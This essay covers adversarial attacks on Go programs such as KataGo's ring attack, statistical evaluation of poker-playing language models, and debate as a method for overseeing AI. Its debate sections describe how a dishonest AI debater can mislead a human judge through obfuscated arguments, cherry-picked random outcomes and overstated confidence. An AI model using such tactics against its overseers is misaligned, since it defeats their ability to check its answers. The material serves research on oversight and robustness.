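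Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing whenever doing so could change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a second, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

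KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the second attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

Yet even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and finding the passing trick had taken only 0.13 percent. An attacker can therefore find a flaw in a strategy without being as strong as the player who uses it, although this one needed a copy of the program and a lot of computing power.

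Using the flaw took much less effort than finding it. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but ordinary use was not a search for a defeating reply, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

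These games also qualify Irving and colleagues' remark about judging AlphaZero's moves. An amateur may still be unable to assess most of KataGo's moves, but can see that it has lost an enormous group of stones and that this happens game after game.

### Repairing the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions that resembled the ring attack. The attacker won less and less often, and eventually lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

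Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, they trained an attacker and then taught KataGo to beat it, repeating the process for nine rounds. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same experiments, compares this process to the arms race in cybersecurity. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which mostly combines information from neighboring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some researchers had suspected that the older design caused the blindness to large rings.

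| Repair | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used some form of the ring attack. Another attacker used a different trick, getting the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. A rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

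The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the final program could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. Training it took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

In the nine-round experiment, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to stop known ones. But little of what the repaired program learned carried over to variants of an attack, which people can easily handle once they understand one version.

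In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer said there might be so many variants because rings can differ in size, in the groups inside them and in how they interact with other groups. Rings are also too rare in self-play for the program to learn all the combinations. An attacker will probably find one or two flaws and concentrate on them, leaving many others undiscovered. The number of flaws a search finds is therefore a poor guide to how many remain.

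A search can instead aim for variety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations in which a fixed program fails. MADRID does not train a new player to exploit the program, so it is faster than the attacks on KataGo. It also does not depend on how the program works internally.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a network that alternates between layers of the older design and transformer layers. They started 720 games from positions that already contained a ring and had the original attacker play on. The attacker succeeded in 24 percent of games against the mixed network and 70 percent against a network of the older design. This suggests that the mixed network handles rings better, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, which is how the earlier repairs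 were defeated.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because his team added many more examples to its training. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved and expects KataGo to still misjudge some unusual combinations.

### Testing against opponents who adapt

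In computer security, a defense can stop every attack in a fixed test and still fail soon after release. Its designers have usually seen the test attacks, or similar ones, while real attackers study the finished defense and look for a way around it. In a serious test, therefore, the attackers know how the defense works and have time to change their methods.

An overseer therefore has to restart the search after every repair. The overseer should also keep some of the searchers away from the people making the repairs, as with the separate attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained. Otherwise, the repaired strategy may beat only the searchers used in repairing it.

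A report of a failed search is more useful if it describes the searcher's methods, access and computing budget. "Nobody found a winning reply" could mean that one expert played for an afternoon or that a program trained for months on a large computer. Timbers and colleagues suggest using the effort needed to find an exploit as a measure of strength in its own right. A strategy that takes a hundred times as much effort to beat as its predecessor may be good enough against opponents who cannot search that extensively, even though a defeating reply exists. But one opponent who finds that reply may publish it, as happened with the ring attack, and everyone else can then use it with little effort.

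Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defending program keep learning while attackers study it. Its changing strategy would be harder for attackers to exploit, but also harder for the overseer to judge, because earlier tests would apply to a strategy the program no longer follows.

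## Judging strategy by results

An overseer who cannot follow a poker match can still count the chips at the end, without knowing either player's strategy. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives this as a main reason for testing language models on games, which provide a "clear, unambiguous signal of success".

Self-play training, the method behind AlphaZero, also relies on results. A program can easily play millions of games against itself, so good and bad luck even out. An overseer usually has far fewer results to judge from.

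### How many hands it takes

A strong professional poker player wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). That is an average of 0.05 big blinds per hand, while a player can easily win or lose 20 in a single hand.

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the result of one hand, which measures how widely results spread around their average. The average of *n* independent hands then has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. To confirm an edge of *d* at the 95 percent level, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, so the number of hands required is

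*n* = (1.96 × *σ* / *d*)²

If the standard deviation is 20 big blinds per hand, confirming an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand takes (1.96 × 20 / 0.05)² = 784², or about 615,000 hands. A person who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, would need 256 days. Confirming an edge half that size would take four times as many hands.

Even this figure is optimistic. A player whose true edge is exactly 5 per 100 will do worse than that in half of all matches, and so has only a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes about 1.25 million hands.

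Real matches are much shorter. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's own matches between programs, the standard deviation was about 13 big blinds per hand. At that level, the margin of error after 80,000 hands is about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly as large as Claudico's loss.

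*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) cites a price of 7 to 30 cents per hand for running language models, at which 615,000 hands would cost between $43,000 and $184,000.

### Subtracting the luck

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts that amount. In three-card poker, for example, when both players follow equilibrium strategies, the first player loses an average of 1 chip with the jack, loses 1/3 of a chip with the queen and wins 7/6 chips with the king, for an average loss of 1/18 of a chip across the three cards.

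The first correction, for the cards, equals the average value before the deal minus the value of the card dealt. For a king, this is −1/18 − 7/6 = −11/9, so if the player wins two chips with a king, the overseer records 2 − 11/9 = 7/9. The correction is 5/18 for a queen and 17/18 for a jack. The three cards are equally likely and their corrections add up to zero, so the corrections leave the player's expected result unchanged.

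The corrections cancel even if the estimated values are wrong. If an overseer valued a jack and a queen at 0 each and a king at 3, the expected average would be 1 and the corrections would be 1, 1 and −2, which also add up to zero. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, and very poor ones can add noise, but neither player gains from them on average.

The same method works for a player's own random choices. Suppose betting the jack against a different opponent is worth −1/2 and checking it is worth −1. A player who bets it one time in three averages −5/6. The correction is −5/6 + 1/2 = −1/3 after a bet and −5/6 + 1 = 1/6 after a check. The player checks twice as often as they bet, so these corrections also cancel out on average.

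AIVAT also averages over the other cards the player could have held. If the first player bets a jack and an opponent with a queen calls, the player loses two chips. The opponent cannot see the player's card, so they would also have called if the player had bet a king. A player who always bets a king and bets a jack one time in three is three times as likely to hold the king as the jack after betting, so AIVAT records ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1 instead of −2. This averaging removes the luck of the player's own cards, so the card corrections mainly have to account for the opponent's cards and those dealt face up.

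The last two steps require knowing the probabilities behind only one player's choices. To test a system whose workings are hidden, an overseer can therefore have it play against a program whose strategy is known.

In no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues reduced the spread from about 13 big blinds per hand to 4. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the spread, so this reduction means playing about a tenth as many hands. The match of 615,000 hands would shrink to about 61,500, or from 256 days to 26. The reduction was larger in Li and colleagues' data, where the variance (the square of the spread) fell by a median factor of 54 in 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model setups.

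### How the correction can go wrong

The poker program Pluribus lost chips overall in its experiment against human professionals, but AIVAT, a method that uses estimated values of game situations to correct for luck, showed that it had played better than they did. An overseer who accepts this result is trusting the corrected score over the actual one, so it matters who chose the estimated values and when.

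*AIVAT*'s proof allows arbitrary estimates, but they must be fixed. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead chose them after seeing the results of 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment. When they picked the values that made the corrected results as consistent as possible, every player appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. Other values produced overwhelming statistical evidence that Pluribus was winning, and still others produced equally overwhelming evidence that it was losing. The overseer should therefore insist that the evaluator record the estimates before the match begins.

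An evaluator can also mislead an overseer by watching the results and stopping at a convenient moment. The 95 percent level applies to a match whose length was fixed in advance. In a simulated leaderboard, Li and colleagues kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped the first time it favored a player who had no edge. They wrongly declared an edge in 61 percent of cases. They recommend intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. These intervals are wider, but they let an evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

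### Good decisions that turn out badly

People make a related mistake when they judge a single decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their outcomes. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision more highly when the man survived than when he died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. Outcomes affected the ratings even though the students who were asked about it said that they should not.

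Poker commentary can show the same bias. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 language models play 20,000 hands at tables of ten. It compares how different models played the same pair of aces with the same shared cards. Their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. Vals AI praised the most profitable play for its "excellent value extraction". However, the model that made it had described a bet of 150 chips as about a third of its stack, while calculating that it would have only 59 chips left. The bet may still have been good, but the reasoning behind it was wrong, however many chips it won.

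An overseer can still use outcomes as evidence of whether a decision was sound. Suppose that sound decisions succeed 60 percent of the time and unsound ones 40 percent, and that the overseer initially thinks both equally likely. One success should raise the probability that the decision was sound from 50 to 60 percent. If the same person makes ten independent decisions of the same quality and seven succeed, the probability that they were sound rises to about 84 percent. The error Baron and Hershey found is different, because their students already knew everything the doctor had known, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the choice.

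### Ratings depend on the opponents

A long match can show that one player beats another, but not how either would do against somebody else. Suppose ten people hold a rock-paper-scissors tournament in which everyone plays everyone else once. Three always choose rock, six always choose scissors, and one always chooses paper. Each rock player beats the six scissors players, loses to the paper player and ties with the other two, for a net score of 5, the best in the tournament. If five of the scissors players switch to paper while the rock players keep choosing rock, each rock player's score falls to −5, the worst in the tournament.

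A player who chose at random with equal probabilities would average zero in both tournaments and win neither. But this is the only strategy that no opponent can beat on average. If a player always chooses rock, for example, an opponent who notices can win every game by choosing paper.

Elo ratings, developed for chess, give each player a single number. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors. If they meet equally often, all three get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even result for every match, although one side always wins.

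Such cycles also occur in Go. The program that beat KataGo with the ring attack loses to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) examines games from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II and suggests that cycles are most common at intermediate skill levels. Players at those levels have many different styles, each strong against some and weak against others, while the very worst and very best players have fewer. If this is right, a single rating is least reliable for players who are competent but far from perfect, which has roughly been the level of language models in poker.

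### Language models against each other

Game Arena, the testing site where Kelly announced a poker tournament, has since published a much larger set of results. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models each played 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against every other model, 900,000 hands in total. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every sequence of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. The players saw each other's cards after every hand and kept a record for 100 hands, so they had a chance to adapt.

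The same models also played chess and Werewolf, an eight-player game of deception. Two players are secretly werewolves. They eliminate a villager each night, and during the day everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. Among the villagers, the Seer can learn another player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect someone. The table gives the results as of February 2026. A dash means the model has no Werewolf rating.

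| Model | Poker: big blinds won per 100 hands | Chess rating (lowest model = 0) | Werewolf rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 933 | 3 |
| o3 | 29.7 | 1,009 | – |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 773 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 236 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8 | 189 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5 | 1,297 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 1,325 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 632 | 6 |
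| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 525 | 8 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth in poker, so success in one strategic game is weak evidence of skill in another.

The order of the poker averages could also have been quite different with other entrants. Only GPT-5.2 had a winning record against every opponent. Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, but it came third overall because it beat weak opponents very heavily, winning 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini, for example. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55 percent against Gemini 3 Flash.

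A model's general style predicted its results no better. When acting first, GPT-5.2 raised with 92 percent of its hands and GPT-5 mini with 98 percent, but their results differed by more than 140 big blinds per 100 hands. An overseer who judged them by aggression alone would have rated them about equally.

Even when everyone agrees on the opponents, the choice of score can change the ranking. In *Poker Arena*, Claude won the most chips but came fifth on the average of the nine skill scores, while Grok came first on that average and second in chips.

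In Werewolf, a model's result also depends on its teammates and its role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used about 31,500 games to estimate how much each model contributed in each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lowered their team's chances of winning when they played the Seer, possibly because they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. Someone looking only at the number of wins could not tell which role a model played badly.

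### Language models against a superhuman opponent

An overseer can avoid depending on a changing pool of opponents by always using the same strong one. The GTO Wizard Benchmark, released in March 2026, does this with GTO Wizard AI, a program that learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. In 2022, the program beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, without tools or examples, and corrected the results with AIVAT.

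| Player | Raw result per 100 hands | Result after correction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

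Going by chips alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat a superhuman program by a wide margin. But with a standard deviation of 20 big blinds per hand, the margin of error after 5,000 hands is 55 big blinds per 100 hands, so luck could easily account for both wins. After correcting for luck, both models lost. Even then, the top three scores in the table are too close to rank confidently.

Against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 did little better than a player who always folds. Gemini 3 Pro lost only 30.1, although it had done far worse than Grok 4 in Game Arena. Differences in prompts and stack sizes between the two tests may explain part of the reversal, but Grok 4's success in Game Arena depended on weak opponents, and GTO Wizard AI is a stronger player.

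Some of the models' mistakes were basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. GPT-4 once saw three fives among the shared cards and concluded that both players had five of a kind, which is impossible with an ordinary deck. Other mistakes were strategic. When GTO Wizard AI opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its best hands, so an observant opponent would know that a reraise meant a strong hand and could fold.

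GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent, so the benchmark barely penalizes this second kind of mistake, just as an equilibrium opponent in three-card poker wins the same amount however often the other player bluffs. Provost and colleagues explain that the score counts moves an equilibrium strategy would never make, but not sound moves made too often or too rarely. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 therefore does not measure its exploitability, which could be much larger. Measuring that would require searching for a reply that defeats it.

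Reading the models' explanations doesn't solve the problem either. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that a language model can give fluent, accurate poker commentary and still fail to choose actions with the frequencies an equilibrium requires.

Scores have continued to improve. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports the most recent scores, from May 2026. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0, both less than Slumbot had lost to the same program. The losses fell to 5.7 and 8.7 when the models were given a system that describes each situation, retrieves relevant advice written by human experts and limits the model to reasonable actions. These models came much closer to matching a superhuman program, and newer ones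 have since replaced them. But a model that loses little to this program could still lose heavily to an opponent who looks for weaknesses, as Slumbot did to a simple searcher.

### Decisions that happen only once

Many important decisions are made far fewer than 5,000 times. Suppose a company's acquisitions earn 5 percentage points more than its other investments on average, with a spread of 30 points. By the formula used for poker, confirming this edge would take (1.96 × 30 / 5)², or about 138 acquisitions. At two a year, that would take 69 years, and the company's directors, rivals and markets would change in that time. AIVAT also can't be applied to takeovers, because nobody knows the probabilities of the other side's choices or even of most of the chance events.

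The overseer can instead repeat the decision in a simulation as often as they like, but the results depend on how the simulated opponents behave. When the organizers of Game Arena adjusted the rules of Werewolf to make the game fairer, they had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight roles in 500 games for each set of rules. The villagers won 73 percent of games under the standard rules and 57 percent under the final ones. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that these figures would vary with the model, and use them only to compare sets of rules. Simulated markets and wargames have the same limitation.

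Running more games against the same opponents makes the answer more precise but does not make the opponents more realistic. Varying the opponents is more useful because it shows whether the preferred decision changes. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026) compared two methods of playing late in a poker tournament this way. One used a fixed formula to convert chips into expected prize money, and the other calculated how the tournament was likely to continue. Against simple programs that seldom went all-in, the second method did worse, by up to $100.80 per hand. Its results improved as the opponents went all-in more often, and it overtook the formula when they did so with somewhere between 30 and 40 percent of their hands. An overseer choosing between the methods would therefore need evidence from outside the simulation about whether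 the real opponents go all-in more or less often than that.

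## Debate: having a rival AI supply the replies

Simulated opponents are often too weak, or too unlike real ones, to test a strategy properly. If the strategist is an AI system, the overseer can use a second copy of the same system as the opponent. Irving and colleagues built their oversight method, debate, on this idea, and they explain it with Go. A novice asks AlphaZero for the best move and cannot tell whether the answer is any good. So the novice asks another copy of the program for the best countermove, asks the first copy to respond, and keeps alternating between them until the game ends. Then the novice counts the score to see which copy won.

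### What one game shows about the rest

To prove a forced win in ten moves, with 30 legal moves at each turn, a judge would have to check about 24 million lines of play. In a debate, the judge follows only one, in which each side chooses its moves to win. If both sides play perfectly, the result of that single game shows whether the proposed move wins. A perfect opponent will play a refutation if one exists, and otherwise a perfect proposer will have an answer to whatever the opponent tries.

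Real programs make mistakes. Suppose the proposed move is bad, but the opponent can prove this only by finding five difficult replies in a row, and it finds each one 90 percent of the time. It will find all five in 59 percent of games, so the novice will approve the bad move in the other 41 percent. Playing more games helps if the opponent's mistakes are random.

More games won't help if both copies have the same weakness. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its rival cannot refute. Using two copies of one system guarantees equal strength, but two copies of the original KataGo would both have misjudged the ring attack. A novice who relied on them could have approved the same losing move every time.

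### From moves to arguments

Irving and colleagues want to use debate for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person picks whichever gave the most true and useful information as the winner, and the other loses. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, like the single sequence of moves in a game of Go.

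The method depends on a claim about this game, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true, but they also prove what would follow in an ideal case. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Without any help, the judge can answer questions in P. If one debater can present evidence *x* about a question *q*, the judge can answer questions in NP. If the other debater can reply with *y*, the answer is yes when

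there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts.

Each further statement in the debate adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of statements, optimal debating gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Hex or in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

A debate can settle questions that would take the judge too long to work through, because the judge only has to check the point where the two sides finally disagree. Suppose Alice has simulated a million steps of some process and reports both how it ends and its state halfway through. If the ending is wrong, at least one half contains an error, so Bob picks a half with an error and Alice reports the state at its midpoint. They repeat this, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

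Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with *s* elementary operations can answer a question, the judge needs to inspect at most log *s* + 3 bits of the debate. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

### Cards that nobody can show

A debate has to end with something the judge can check. When the evidence is too large for the judge to read, such as an enormous image, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, as long as they cannot fake what they reveal. They point out that arguing about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

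A bluff can leave the debaters in the same position. Suppose a player with a worthless hand bets $200 into a $100 pot, and the opponent folds without showing any cards. The bluff wins $100 on a fold and loses $200 on a call, so it makes money on average only if the opponent folds more than two-thirds of the time. Alice says this opponent folds 80 percent of the time, which makes the bluff worth $40 on average, while Bob says 50 percent, which makes it worth −$50.

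Alice and Bob agree on the arithmetic, so they debate how the opponent plays. Alice says the opponent just folded a fairly good hand, so must fold often. Bob says the opponent had nothing and would have folded to any bet. Neither can show the judge the opponent's cards, and both stories fit everything the judge has seen. Another round of argument would only produce more claims of the same kind.

Playing out the hand, as one would play out a Go position, doesn't solve the problem. If Bob takes the opponent's seat and can see the bettor's cards, Bob will call every bluff, so every bluff will look like a mistake. If Bob can't see them, the right reply depends on how often the bettor makes the same bet with a strong hand, which a single hand doesn't show.

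Irving and colleagues also describe a second problem, which is caused by chance. The method of repeatedly halving a simulation works only if each step has one correct result. When a step depends on chance, a dishonest debater can choose its result. Suppose Alice simulates 20 bluffs that each have an even chance of success, and reports that all 20 succeeded. This would happen about once in a million simulations, but each success is plausible by itself, so Bob has no false step to point to.

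One remedy is to fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question. A judge can easily do this for a card game by shuffling the deck beforehand. For more complicated processes, Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic AI systems could learn to debate this way, especially if small changes have large effects. Bob could instead show another plausible simulation with the opposite result, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a fair simulation, and Irving and colleagues left this problem unsolved.

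### What the debaters can settle

The debaters can argue about a complete strategy instead of a single bet, so that nobody has to reveal a card. In three-card poker, Alice might propose always bluffing with a jack. Bob replies with a complete strategy that always calls with a queen, and the judge averages the results over the six possible deals. Alice loses 5/18 of a chip per hand, whereas a perfect strategy would lose 1/18. Alice can object if Bob's strategy depends on a card that the opponent could not see.

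Alice has to submit the whole strategy before seeing Bob's reply. Irving and colleagues found that such commitments matter in a small experiment where two programs argued about which handwritten digit a picture showed. The programs took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge. When the judge saw six random pixels instead, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4 percent if the liar could change its answer.

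A debate can also settle how often something happened, if there are records. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about whether most published papers support a claim, and the same reasoning applies to poker. Suppose an overseer has complete records of 900 large bets by a program and wants to know whether it had a strong hand on most of them. Alice marks 600 of the bets as strong. If the true number is 450 or less, at least 150 of those marks are false, so a bet that Bob picks at random from the 600 has at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie. Ten independent picks would expose one about 94 percent of the time.

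If Alice marks only 451 bets as strong, a single false mark could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 451 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Finally, the debaters can state their beliefs as probabilities, which the judge scores against later events. In the dispute over the $200 bluff, the judge can't see the opponent's cards but can see how often the opponent folds to the next hundred bets of that kind. The judge can then easily check that rate against Alice's estimate of 80 percent and Bob's of 50 percent. This may not work for a takeover or a war, because there may never be a second similar decision.

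The scoring rule affects whether debaters gain by exaggerating their confidence. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, considers an event that has a 98 percent chance of happening. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, a debater who claims 99.99 percent will beat an honest one 98 percent of the time. It recommends scoring each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The exaggerator then gains 0.02 points over the honest debater when the event happens and loses 5.3 when it doesn't, for an average loss of about 0.09.

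### How far the methods reach in theory

Researchers have compared debate with other oversight methods by the hardest problems each can handle with optimal play. In market making, one AI system predicts what the judge will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. In debate with cross-examination, the judge saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so it cannot adjust its answers accordingly. This resembles the team games in which two teammates cannot communicate, so an opponent can catch them in a contradiction.

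| Oversight method | Class it reaches | Games in the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Two players, perfect information, limited number of moves (Hex, Othello) |
| Market making | EXPTIME | Two players, perfect information, unlimited moves (chess, checkers) |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXPTIME | Teams with hidden information, limited number of moves |

The table suggests that debate could help judge a complete poker strategy specified by a short program, because finding the best reply to such a strategy is a PSPACE problem when the game has a limited length. No class in the table covers the question of which cards the opponent held in a particular hand, because no amount of computation can supply that missing fact.

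*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that these results assume AI systems of unlimited strength and a judge who can solve any problem in P. A method reaches a complexity class if the judge can run it in a way that makes an optimal system answer every question in that class correctly. The judge may be unable to verify an answer, and then has to trust it because the system is optimal.

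One reader objected that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, none can play these games optimally, so an argument about optimal play has no bearing on the safety of machines people can build. Another replied that the complexity classes are only an analogy. A person can solve a small example of an NP-complete problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Irving and colleagues also call their theorem an analogy and do not expect practical systems to handle all of PSPACE.

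Even near-optimal debate is hard to reach, because a debater can choose any sentence as its next move. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) count 2ⁿ possible messages of length *n*, where *n* may be in the hundreds or thousands. Many standard methods for learning an equilibrium need more computation for each additional option, so they can't handle this many messages without a shortcut.

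### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses a very large number that is known to have factors, although nobody can find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has none, and splits the argument into two claims, that it has no factor below some number *X* and no factor above it. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but not which one. Each claim can be split again, and a debater who always knew where to object could find the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise say that an honest proof must contain an error somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong with either argument.

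Someone defending a strategy could argue in the same way. Suppose Alice divides all possible replies to a Go program into 1,024 groups and claims that no group contains a winning reply. Bob may strongly suspect that one does, since researchers have beaten every earlier version, but not know which one. If he has to halve the groups ten times, guessing each time which half to keep, his chance of reaching the right group is 1 in 1,024.

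This greatly reduces what debate can achieve. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is like NP except that the checker can use random numbers. Writing out the whole argument is often impossible too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is far too long to produce.

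### Winning without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to check and judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability was, but only if Alice named the right direction.

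Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among 1,000, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks, Bob's probability is almost certainly off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing. Bob can therefore reject the argument without finding its flaw.

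Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's reward low without needing vastly more computation. The computation he needs still depends heavily on how Alice divides the argument. In their proof, it grows more than eightfold with each claim she adds to a step.

But Bob could say the same about 1,000 claims that are all true, so an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, at least a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. But one error is enough to overturn an argument that needs every step to be right. The method rejects such arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A July 2026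 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

Li and colleagues later found a simpler method for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive or picks one of its claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every question instead of an average.

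With majority arguments like the one about the drug, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each level. If the argument has five levels, Bob will follow the errors all the way down about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts, so a few thousand attempts should be enough. If each claim depended on 99 others, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion (99⁵) claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for individual verdicts.

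These results favor stable claims about strategy, such as "This strategy won most of its recorded games by a wide margin", which a few errors in the records would not overturn. The claim "No reply defeats this strategy" is as unstable as possible, because one counterexample refutes it. Alice needs a different kind of evidence to defend it, such as a certificate based on the rules of the game.

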